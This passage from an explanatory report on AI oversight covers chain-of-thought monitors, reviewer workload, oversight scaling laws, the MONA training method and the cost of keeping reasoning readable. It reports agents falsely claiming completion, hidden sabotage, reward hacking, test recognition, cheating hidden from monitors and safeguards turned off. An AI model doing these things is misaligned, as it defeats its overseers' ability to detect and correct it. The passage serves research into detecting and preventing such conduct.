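Guan and colleagues tested monitors that saw only the agent's chain of thought, only its actions and final answer, or everything. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and answers, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Agents that reasoned at greater length were usually easier to monitor.

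One exception was a set of tasks in which the agent's tools did not work and some agents falsely reported that they had finished. Such a lie takes little reasoning, so the chain of thought often contained no sign of it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the research, also reports very low monitorability in a test of whether agents side with the user in a personal dispute. Every monitor in the study was an OpenAI model, which may have made OpenAI's own agents look easier to monitor than those of other companies.

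The researchers also varied the monitor. More capable models generally made better monitors, and reasoning models improved when they had more computing time to think before judging. They improved faster with added computing time when they could read the agent's chain of thought. A developer can therefore increase oversight capacity by giving the monitor more computing power, and the increase is larger if the agent's reasoning stays readable. Keeping it readable has its own drawback, called the monitorability tax.

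Another way to use computing power is to question the agent afterwards. The researchers asked it, for example, whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the resulting chain of thought. This raised monitorability, especially for agents that had reasoned only briefly the first time. Showing the monitor just the agent's reply helped less, because agents revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies. The results are preliminary, but a developer needs to use the extra computing power only on cases that seem to need a closer look.

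### The people behind the monitor

A monitor's score is the same whether the agent misbehaves often or rarely. This makes the score good for comparing models, but it doesn't show how many warnings people will have to review.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones scores 0.89. It flags 90 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one warning in a hundred is correct. The reviewer from the earlier example, who can judge 30 items a day, would need 336 days to review one day's warnings.

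If the company has ten such reviewers, they can check 300 warnings a day. If they choose at random, they would see about three of the 90 harmful actions. If the company makes the monitor stricter, so that it catches only 70% of harmful actions but wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless ones, its score falls to 0.70. But it then produces only about 170 warnings, so the reviewers can check them all and see all 70 of the harmful actions it caught. The monitor with the lower score is far better for this company. If the reviewers recognise only 75% of the faults they see, as in the planted-error example, they stop about 52 harmful actions, compared with two before.

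Developers already ration human attention this way. In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, the document describing the model's safety tests, OpenAI said that its monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4 and that people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that its staff had rated 3, and the monitor gave at least a 3 in 97.6% of the runs. For 63 transcripts that staff considered borderline, the figure was 69%.

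The monitor's instructions describe the types of misbehaviour to look for. To estimate how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar type, OpenAI removed the relevant description and ran the monitor again. It still rated 95% of the serious cases 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half of them 3, so most would have been flagged but left unread. OpenAI was developing further checks to find unusual cases among those with lower ratings.

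OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much review time the cutoff saves. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor scored 34 of Astra's results at 3 or higher and roughly 7,400 (13.6%) at 1 or 2. A reviewer who handles 30 items a day could read the serious cases in little more than a day, but would need about 246 days to read the minor ones.

The card also shows the effect of the cutoff. OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out secret sabotage alongside ordinary coding work. A monitor that read the full record caught almost all of the sabotage, but OpenAI had set it to catch as much as possible with little concern for false alarms. The system OpenAI runs in practice has to decide which warnings are urgent enough to page the security team, and it sometimes gave the sabotage a lower priority. Recognising the sabotage was apparently easier than deciding, among many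 other warnings, that it deserved immediate attention.

### Legibility and coverage

Someone who receives a monitor's warning has to work out what the agent was doing, so it matters whether people, as well as monitors, can read the agent's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes two scores for this, each from 0 to 4.

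Legibility measures whether the person who set the task could follow the chain of thought. Gibberish gets 0, as does reasoning in a different language from the question. Reasoning that is easy to follow throughout gets 4, even if it is confused or wrong. Coverage measures whether the chain of thought contains all the steps that this person would need to reach the same answer. An empty chain of thought gets 0 and a complete proof gets 4. The two scores are independent, so a complete proof in the wrong language gets 4 for coverage and 0 for legibility.

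An AI model grades the chains of thought, which makes the method cheap enough to use before every release. To check the grader, the researchers damaged good chains of thought in known ways. When they encoded the text or rewrote it in an invented language, legibility scores fell to half the maximum or less. When they removed important steps, coverage scores fell, but the remaining text often stayed legible.

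They grade the model's reasoning only on hard questions that it answered correctly. On an easy question, the model might find the answer without writing anything down and then compose an explanation to fit. They exclude wrong answers because these often come with muddled reasoning, so a low score could reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of openness. Graded this way, five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored 97% to 100% for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage.

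Choosing questions gets harder as models improve. GPT-6 Astra can do far more without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could, so questions that forced the models of 2025 to reason in text may no longer do so. A full score on such a question would show that the model wrote a good explanation, but would be weak evidence that it needed the written steps. Emmons and colleagues also note that their scores describe how models reason by default. The scores do not test a model that is trying to mislead its overseer.

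### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

The tests so far measure particular agents and monitors. To plan ahead, a developer would also want to know how much stronger an agent can become before its overseer can no longer cope. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, approach this by treating oversight as a game that either the overseer or the agent wins, and giving each an Elo rating, the type of rating used for chess players. The difference between the ratings determines the overseer's chance of winning:

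p = 1 / (1 + 10^((agent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. Turning the formula round gives the lead that the overseer needs for a chosen level of reliability:

lead = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

| Chance that oversight succeeds | Lead the overseer needs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points |
| 75% | 191 points |
| 90% | 382 points |
| 99% | 798 points |
| 99.9% | 1,200 points |

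Each tenfold reduction in failures requires roughly another 400 points. These points measure skill at the oversight task. General ability is rated separately, and the researchers took those ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A model below some level of general ability can't do the task at all. Above that level, its task rating rises with general ability but may eventually stop rising, as it does in noughts and crosses once players play perfectly. The slope of the rising part is the number of task points a model gains for each point of general ability.

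The slope can be used to calculate how much stronger than its overseer an agent can be. Suppose an overseer leads by 500 points on a task when the agent is its equal in general ability, and the agent gains half a point on the task for each further general point. The overseer needs a lead of 382 points for 90% reliability, which leaves 118 to spare, so the agent can be up to 236 general points stronger. If the agent gains a full point on the task for each general point, the limit is 118. For 99% reliability, the overseer is 298 points short even when the two are equal in general ability, so the developer must use a weaker agent, find a better overseer or change the task. Restricting what the agent may do is one way to change the task so that the overseer starts further ahead.

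Engels and colleagues measured real slopes by having up to 14 language models play four games against each other. In Mafia, five players try to identify a sixth who secretly works against them. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers to a question and picks one. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden flaw in a program. In Wargames, the overseer tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping the company that built it.

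| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success of nested oversight at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge improves, the debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, the agent faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The overseer improves, the agent hardly does | 9.4% |

The slopes differ because general ability helps with different things in each game. Debaters gain little because an opponent can answer a more persuasive model, while a better judge makes fuller use of both arguments. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often mainly because more of their altered programs worked. When a program did work, the overseer was no less likely to find the flaw in a stronger model's version. In Wargames, strong and weak models tried much the same strategies, which may be why the stronger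 ones did not escape more often.

The last column of the table covers nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so five steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. For all five to succeed 90% of the time, the overseer would need a lead of about 669 points at every step. The percentages in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game. Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest, but it is barely better than no oversight because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Wargames has the lowest figure even though its slopes favour the overseer, which suggests that the overseer starts too far behind to catch up.

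The method is more useful than the estimates it produced. The researchers ran most of the games between February and April 2025, on models that are now old. The strongest model was 274 points above the weakest in general ability, so the estimates for a gap of 400 assume that the slopes stay the same beyond the range tested. The agents misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and the games are much simpler than the work agents do now. Despite these limits, developers should probably still prefer forms of oversight in which the overseer starts ahead and gains more from greater ability than the agent does.

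### Measurements from 2026

Most of the newer evidence comes from the tests of Guan and colleagues. In April 2026 they publicly released most of the test data, and OpenAI committed to reporting results in the system cards of its future frontier reasoning models for as long as it relies on reading their reasoning. Other developers have begun to use the tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the model Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, using the same monitor, and finds them equally monitorable on the process tests.

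OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported monitorability similar to that of earlier GPT-5 models, with declines in two tests based on medical cases. The agent caused one decline and the monitor caused the other, which shows that monitorability depends on both. In the first test, the agent became more likely to adopt the patient's own diagnosis, but in its reasoning it treated that diagnosis with suspicion and did not cite it as evidence. The monitor reasonably concluded that the diagnosis had made no difference. In the second test, the agent sometimes considered the correct diagnosis and then rejected it. The monitor, which knew the correct answer, tended to assume wrongly that the agent had chosen it.

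GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed a larger decline. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, Astra's chain of thought was less informative than Sol's own at most lengths, largely because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra reasoned at greater length, except in the test about patients' diagnoses and one about destructive actions. Monitors that saw the full record also generally did worse with Astra.

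Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with the older model. OpenAI found that in two tests Astra's answers acknowledged more openly what had influenced them, but in two others most of the difference came from the monitor misjudging the older model. Monitors generally do better when they can read reasoning, but in the sabotage tests, those that could see Astra's actions caught far more than those that saw only its chain of thought. An agent told to conceal a task can more easily leave it out of its reasoning than avoid doing it.

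OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor for the GPT-5.5 card and GPT-5.6 Sol for the Astra card, so a difference between the two cards' scores could reflect the change of agent, the change of monitor, or both. The comparison within the Astra card is sound because it used the same monitor for both agents. But one monitor and two agents are too few to estimate the slopes needed for Engels and colleagues' budget.

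Developers also use a more indirect measure, how well a model can control its own chain of thought. Testers ask the model to reason in a particular way, for instance without using certain words, and count how often it complies. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model with as much control as Astra might be able to keep incriminating reasoning out of its chain of thought.

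It is unclear whether a model with more control over its reasoning would be harder to monitor in practice. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship varied with the type of control and the type of test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the most capable the company has tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing hidden tasks undetected, and treats this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

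### What the tests do not measure

No test yet shows how often a monitor misses harmful actions in ordinary use. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards, or starting other agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered. That figure includes only the cases the monitoring caught. Estimating how many it missed would require independently checking what the agents had done, in a sample large enough to contain very rare events.

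Tests with known answers avoid that problem, but an agent may recognise them as tests. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra's chain of thought showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found such signs in 41.1% of its samples from Astra at very high reasoning effort, and in 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's aims in either direction.

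OpenAI tried to allow for this by looking only at cases where neither model wrote anything suggesting it suspected a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But the check depends on the chain of thought, and Astra writes out less of its reasoning than Sol. Astra could therefore suspect a test without mentioning it, and no published score distinguishes an agent that behaves well from one that has noticed it is being watched.

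Planting harmful actions in the records of real work would partly avoid the problem of agents recognising staged tasks. But it would test whether the monitor and its reviewers can find actions that someone else wrote, and these might look quite different from the actions an agent would choose when it believed nobody was testing it.

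## How can an agent's plans be kept within its overseer's understanding?

Reviewers and monitors judge an agent after it has made a plan. Developers can also influence what kinds of plans it learns to make during training. Much of that learning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high one. The reward only approximates what the designers want, so an agent can get a high reward without doing what they wanted, which is called reward hacking. Long tasks give an agent more ways to do this, because its early steps can affect how well the overseer can judge the later ones.

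Reinforcement learning does not limit an agent to strategies that human experts can understand. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned strategies that baffled the best players in the world. Scalable oversight tries to expand the range of strategies experts can understand, but in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) doubt that this range will ever cover everything agents can learn. Their method, also called MONA (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), instead trains the agent only towards strategies that experts can already understand.

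"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" divides reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief. In multi-step reward hacking, the high reward requires a combination of at least two actions. MONA addresses only the multi-step kind.

### Rewarding one step at a time

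Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that leads to the largest sum of present and future rewards:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ is the reward for the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. An action that earns nothing now can still be worth learning if it makes a large reward possible 40 steps later. Agents learn long plans this way, whether or not anyone understands them.

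MONA cuts the sum off after the first step and adds a second term:

immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing the action's eventual results. Training is therefore myopic, and any foresight has to come from the overseer.

An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans. In the earlier example, an agent copies a database table at step 3 for a reason that becomes clear only at step 40. Ordinary training reinforces the copying if the database ends up faster. MONA reinforces it only if the overseer, looking at step 3, can see why a copy would be useful. The agent may explain its reason first, and the overseer may take a long time to decide, because nobody is waiting for the result during training. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer's forecast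 could even come from a whole research project.

The agent can also become better at the task than its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action equals the total reward an expert would earn by taking over from there. At every step, the agent then picks the action that leaves the expert best placed. The paper proves that the agent does at least as well as the expert, because the expert's own choice is always among the agent's options. Real overseers can't forecast that accurately, and the guarantee covers only the reward the designers specified, which may be the wrong one.

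### Why the incentive disappears

A small example shows how this can work when the overseer misses the hack. An agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer rewards the tests if they are correct but cannot tell whether they are thorough. The program earns a reward for the share of the agent's own tests that it passes. With invented figures, the choice looks like this:

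| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Sum, which ordinary training maximises | Reward that MONA uses for the test-writing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Under ordinary training, writing trivial tests raises the agent's reward by 0.3, so it learns to write them. Under MONA, the reward for the program does not affect how the agent learns to write tests, so the agent gains nothing from trivial ones, even though the overseer has not noticed any difference between trivial tests and other tests.

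If the overseer vaguely prefers thorough tests and gives the trivial ones 0.7, their sum is still 1.7, and ordinary training still favours the trivial tests. To prevent the hack, the overseer's penalty would have to exceed everything the agent later gains from it. With MONA, any preference is enough, because there is no later gain to outweigh. But if the overseer has no preference, MONA gives the agent no reason to write thorough tests either.

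Farquhar and colleagues state the general result as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could earn a higher reward by controlling that thing directly. When choosing an action, an agent under ordinary training has a control incentive over the current state of its surroundings, all later states and all rewards still to come. A MONA agent has one only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which a control incentive exists wherever a path runs from the agent's action, through the thing in question, to something that counts towards the agent's reward. Later rewards do not count towards a MONA agent's reward for the current step, so no such path runs through later states.

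MONA still rewards the agent for the overseer's approval, so the agent has an incentive to make an action look good whether or not it is. This incentive could cause serious harm, because the studies of agent traces showed that people often accept wrong answers when the process looks reasonable. MONA does remove the incentive to use one step to prepare to deceive the overseer at a later one.

The theorem describes what training rewards, but a trained agent may still behave differently. It could pick up aims from another part of its training and pursue them over many steps. Richard Ngo made a related objection to myopic training in 2020, arguing that a model might learn to plan ahead even if its training takes no account of later steps. An agent might also take the first step of a hack by accident, because that step happened to look good, and then find that it can complete the rest. Farquhar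 and colleagues accept that there is no guarantee against either, but they consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than hacks that training actively searches for.

### Approval-directed agents and process supervision

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which would take whichever action they expected an overseer to rate most highly after long consideration. Such an agent acts on an idea only if both it and the overseer think the idea is good, so the less capable of the two limits what the agent can do. Christiano expected errors in this design to do less harm than errors in an agent's goal, because a careless overseer would get a careless agent, whereas a wrongly specified goal could produce an agent that works against its users. Farquhar and colleagues later turned the idea of training on approval into MONA, a method they could test.

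MONA also resembles process supervision, which rewards a model for each step of its work instead of only for the final result. Uesato and colleagues proposed it in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023. But process supervision alone does not determine how far into the future the agent is trained to maximize reward. If a developer rewards each step and then trains the agent on the sum, the agent learns steps that look good individually and also lead to a high final reward, and some of those steps will be hacks. In MONA's two experiments with language models, the ordinary agents received the same step-by-step rewards as the MONA agents, so comparing them also tests whether process supervision is enough without myopia.

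### Three experiments

The first experiment put the test-writing example into practice. The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, on 649 short programming problems. For each problem, the agent wrote ten tests, and a second copy of the model judged whether they were valid and correct. The agent then wrote a program and was rewarded for passing those tests, minus a penalty for the program's length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They ran each method ten times.

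Agents from ordinary training earned more reward than MONA agents, but their programs did worse on tests the agents had never seen. After about 500 rounds of training, an ordinary agent that had to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later, the ordinary agents wrote programs that always returned the same value.

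The reward scheme made cheating unusually attractive. The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program, so an ordinary agent could lose most of the test reward and still increase its total. The penalty for length typically subtracted between 0.2 and 1.0, when passing every test earned 1.0, which favoured very short programs. The experiment convincingly shows that MONA removes this hack, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a hack under a more careful scheme.

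In the second experiment, the same model assessed invented applications for a $5,000 loan. It first summarised each application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

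MONA agents reached about that level, while ordinary agents exceeded it. To confirm that nationality was the reason, the researchers changed only that detail in each application. The ordinary agents then did much worse, while the MONA agents did as well as before. Yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1 for both kinds of agent. An overseer who relied on this monitor would have concluded that neither kind used nationality. The results were similar across five runs of each method.

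The third experiment used a much simpler agent on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the attempt ended when a camera detected a box going in. Each box pushed in added 1 to the agent's reward and each move subtracted 0.01, so an agent that did as intended in six moves would earn 0.94. If it first blocked the camera with a box, it could push in both boxes. That might take 20 moves but would earn 1.80.

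Here the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the training looked. An agent trained to look one step ahead, as in MONA, pushed in one box and did not block the camera. Agents trained with longer horizons blocked it more often. The researchers also trained neural networks on the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) found in their released data that, at the end of training, ordinary agents hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did as intended 7.7% of the time. For MONA agents, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. MONA also corrected a network that blocked the camera every time at the start of training.

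The overseer's job in this experiment was easy because its approval was calculated from a policy that already solved the task perfectly and pushed in only one box. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents that looked only one step ahead succeeded less often. Even with large errors, the agent did well without hacking at some longer horizon, but finding that horizon required knowing which behaviour counted as a hack.

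The researchers also tried MONA with two agents that bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents experimented with such deals but settled on competitive bidding under both methods, so the experiment left open whether MONA would stop agents from learning to collude.

### What the approval may depend on

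Reward hacking can return when an overseer tries an action and judges it by the result, although this might seem better than forecasting the result. Farquhar and colleagues found this when they tested a version of this approach in the loan experiment. They kept the training myopic but based the approval for each summary on the decision that an untrained copy of the model made after reading it. The agent learned to write summaries that led the other model to decide by nationality, and changing the applicants' nationality again changed the outcome.

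The approval had become a measure of results, so anything that improved the results received approval, whether or not an overseer would have understood it. The same problem would arise with an overseer who could forecast total reward perfectly. That overseer would approve the first step of every hack that increased reward, and MONA would produce the same agent as ordinary training. MONA is safe only if the forecast leaves out gains that the overseer has no good explanation for.

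Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to decide on approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Basis for approval | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A forecast that assumes the overseer will finish the task | Very safe, but excludes plans the overseer could not carry out |
| A forecast that assumes the agent will finish the task | Still quite safe, and allows any plan whose value the overseer can see |
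| A forecast by someone more capable, such as a research team or a prediction market | Allows more plans, but the forecaster may foresee the gains from a hack without recognising it as one |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task | The agent may learn to steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulation | Prevents only hacks that the simulation cannot reproduce |
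| The result when the agent finishes the task in reality | The same as ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and used it for the main experiments. It relies on plans being easier to evaluate than to devise. The order is based mostly on reasoning, since the experiments compared only a few of the options.

Basing approval on forecasts also takes more work, because developers can measure outcomes automatically but someone has to make the forecasts. The test-writing agent made up to 16 attempts in each round of training, or about 8,000 in 500 rounds. The reviewer from the earlier examples, spending 12 minutes on each attempt, would need 267 days to judge them. The researchers used an AI model instead, and most developers would have to do the same. MONA therefore needs a reliable AI judge, and the agent has an incentive to exploit any weakness in that judge.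 However, this oversight takes place during training, so it doesn't take up reviewers' time once the agent is in use.

### Good plans that nobody understands

MONA excludes plans whose value the overseer cannot see, which removes good plans along with bad ones. For example, Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, but after the game they recognised it as brilliant. An overseer forecasting the move's value would have rated it poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would have found it hard or impossible to learn.

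In Go, the loss would have brought no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly and a strange move that wins is a good move. Few other tasks have such a clear measure of success. If an agent that runs a business makes a strange decision and reported profits rise, the agent may have found something people had missed, or it may have found a flaw in how they measure profit. Farquhar and colleagues argue that overseers can't be relied on to tell which has happened, or even to notice that there is something to check. MONA makes most sense for tasks where a high reward is weak evidence of a good result.

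Christiano described the same dilemma in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do.

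The size of that range depends partly on how well an agent can explain itself. Once players had studied Move 37, they could see why it worked, and an overseer who heard a good explanation in advance might have approved it. But an agent whose reward depends on its explanations will learn to make them persuasive, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

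The experiments do not measure how much performance MONA gives up in ordinary use. Each of the three tasks contained a hack that the researchers had planned for, so the MONA agents could do better at what the designers wanted despite earning less reward. Ordinary training would usually do better on a task with an accurate reward and no hack to find, but nobody knows how much better on realistic work. Whether to accept this loss is part of the broader question of when to give up capability to make agents easier to understand.

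### The size of a step

MONA protects only against hacks that span more than one step. In the test-writing task, the agent could have used a single step to write a program that recognised each of its ten tests and returned the expected answer. Only the overseer's judgement of that step, or a rule such as the penalty for length, would discourage this.

Designers decide what counts as a step. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to, and natural choices include one turn in a conversation or one request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate each one accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm in a single step. A step could be a long stretch of work for a weak agent, but they say it may be very short for one far more capable than people, and nobody knows how short.

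Whether the overseer judges single actions or blocks of actions affects how much oversight a task needs. If a task takes 40 actions, the overseer can judge each one separately or judge four blocks of ten. Judging single actions requires ten times as many decisions, and the overseer may find it hard to tell what any one action contributes. Judging blocks makes each decision harder, and a hack can span up to ten actions within one block.

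Designers can also keep the steps small and let training count the rewards from the next few steps. In the grid experiment, this tended to make agents better at the task but also more likely to hack. In one version of the experiment, the boxes were partly transparent and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the more steps training could count before hacking appeared. In a real system, the designers wouldn't know the length of the shortest hack, so they would have to guess low.

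### Tests and uses since 2025

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train the systems of early 2025 with MONA, because those agents were fairly weak and did low-stakes work, and developers could usually notice and correct reward hacking. They recommended improving monitoring first, except for developers who could not tolerate even rare hidden failures of some kind and did not trust their monitors to catch them all. They wrote the paper so that the method would be ready for much more capable systems.

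The case for waiting rested on reward hacking being mild and easy to spot, and it has weakened quickly. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, modern agents often cheat. They write fixed answers to the automated tests that check their work, or exploit the tests themselves, sometimes while acknowledging instructions not to. MONA would not prevent hacks that fit within a single step, but agents now work for hours or days, as those that broke into OpenAI's and Hugging Face's computers did, which gives them plenty of time for hacks that take many steps.

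Few tests of MONA seem to have been published since then, and no developer appears to have announced that it trains a released model this way. Heath, an independent researcher, ran a small study that checked the released data and also replaced the perfect approval in the grid experiment with approval that a computer had learned from examples, which is closer to what a developer would have. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

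This result is weak evidence about safety. The agent failed at the task in most attempts, and an agent that can't push one box into a hole is unlikely to manage a more complicated hack. Heath ran most versions only once and trained the agent for 1,536 steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million. With more training, the agent might have learned the task, the hack, or both. The learned approval also came from two models, one that predicted the intended behaviour and one that predicted the hack, so the overseer had already seen the hack it was supposed to prevent. A stronger test would train the agent for about a million steps, with approval learned only from examples of good work.

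## What does it cost to keep an agent's reasoning readable?

A MONA overseer often has to rely on the agent's own account of why a step makes sense, and monitors rely on similar text once the agent is in use. Models began writing out their reasoning because it improved their answers, so at first developers got readable reasoning without giving anything up. Keeping it readable can require a sacrifice, which OpenAI researchers named the monitorability tax in March 2025. Developers may have to leave a useful signal out of training, spend more on computing, accept less accurate answers, or turn down a more efficient model design.

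### Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward

The term comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. They were training a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it had learned to make tests pass without solving the problem. A weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored it and caught 95% of these hacks when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only the agent's actions.

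The researchers then tried penalising the agent whenever the monitor found cheating in its reasoning. The agent cheated less and did better at its tasks after a little of this training, but after more, it kept cheating and no longer wrote about doing so.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests and a penalty of 0.8 if its reasoning mentions cheating. On a problem it can't solve, an honest attempt earns 0, cheating openly earns 0.2 and cheating silently earns 1. The penalty reduces the reward for open cheating but not for silent cheating.

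Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to apply strong optimisation pressure to the chain of thought. Developers who follow this advice give up the early improvement that such pressure brings. When they see an agent planning to cheat, they have to fix the task or the reward, which takes longer than penalising the plan.

Google later accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning, which Baker and colleagues had warned against. It reported the effects in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, excerpted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analysed a small training run that had not contributed to any released model. During the run, hacking-related language in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

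If the run had begun with 100 hacks, about 11 would have been silent and 89 openly discussed. A 26% rise would bring the total to 126, with 46 silent and 80 discussed. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, but a developer who counted only hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the number of these words stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the fall in hacking-related words, although the comparison involves only two runs.

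OpenAI has also accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that the training was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* broadly agreed, and the reviewer said the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The two companies' findings are compatible if the damage depends on the strength and duration of the pressure, as it did in Baker and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has established how much pressure is safe.

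To avoid such accidents, developers have to check every part of a training process that many teams may change. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitorability fragile and recommended that developers consider how each development decision might affect it. The paper had contributors from several leading AI developers.

### Flawed rewards for the final answer

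Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward doesn't fully protect it, because the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three openly available models with rewards that depended only on the answer but favoured the wrong thing. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the model was rewarded for exceeding it. In another, the model scored two responses that people liked equally, and earned more reward for favouring the one by Google's Gemini over the one by Anthropic's Claude. In the third, it was rewarded for programs that passed some but not all of the tests.

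The trained models did what the flawed reward favoured 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained with a correct reward. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the first task, the models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long. The monitor averaged 0.13 on a version of Guan and colleagues' monitorability score. It seldom flagged anything, so it scored lower than a monitor that flags half the work at random.

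These rewards were cruder than most real mistakes. Two of them contradicted the instructions every time, and a developer would quickly notice a model that always exceeded its word limit. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn to hack a reward without visibly reasoning about it, even when nothing penalises that reasoning. Part of the work of keeping reasoning informative is therefore writing accurate rewards, which gets harder as tasks become more complex.

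Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. They collected answers that had earned different rewards, asked a language model to infer what the reward favoured, and added the model's description to the agents' instructions during training. The agents then wrote openly about the flawed reward, and monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. Nobody needs to know the flaw beforehand. But a developer who has an accurate description of it would often do better to correct the reward, so the method is most useful where that is impractical.

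### Running a smaller model for longer

Developers can also keep reasoning readable by using more computing power. A smaller model can often make up for its size by reasoning longer, which also tends to make it easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that replacing a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one at higher effort often makes the reasoning much easier to monitor, with a small loss of capability, but it takes more computing power in total.

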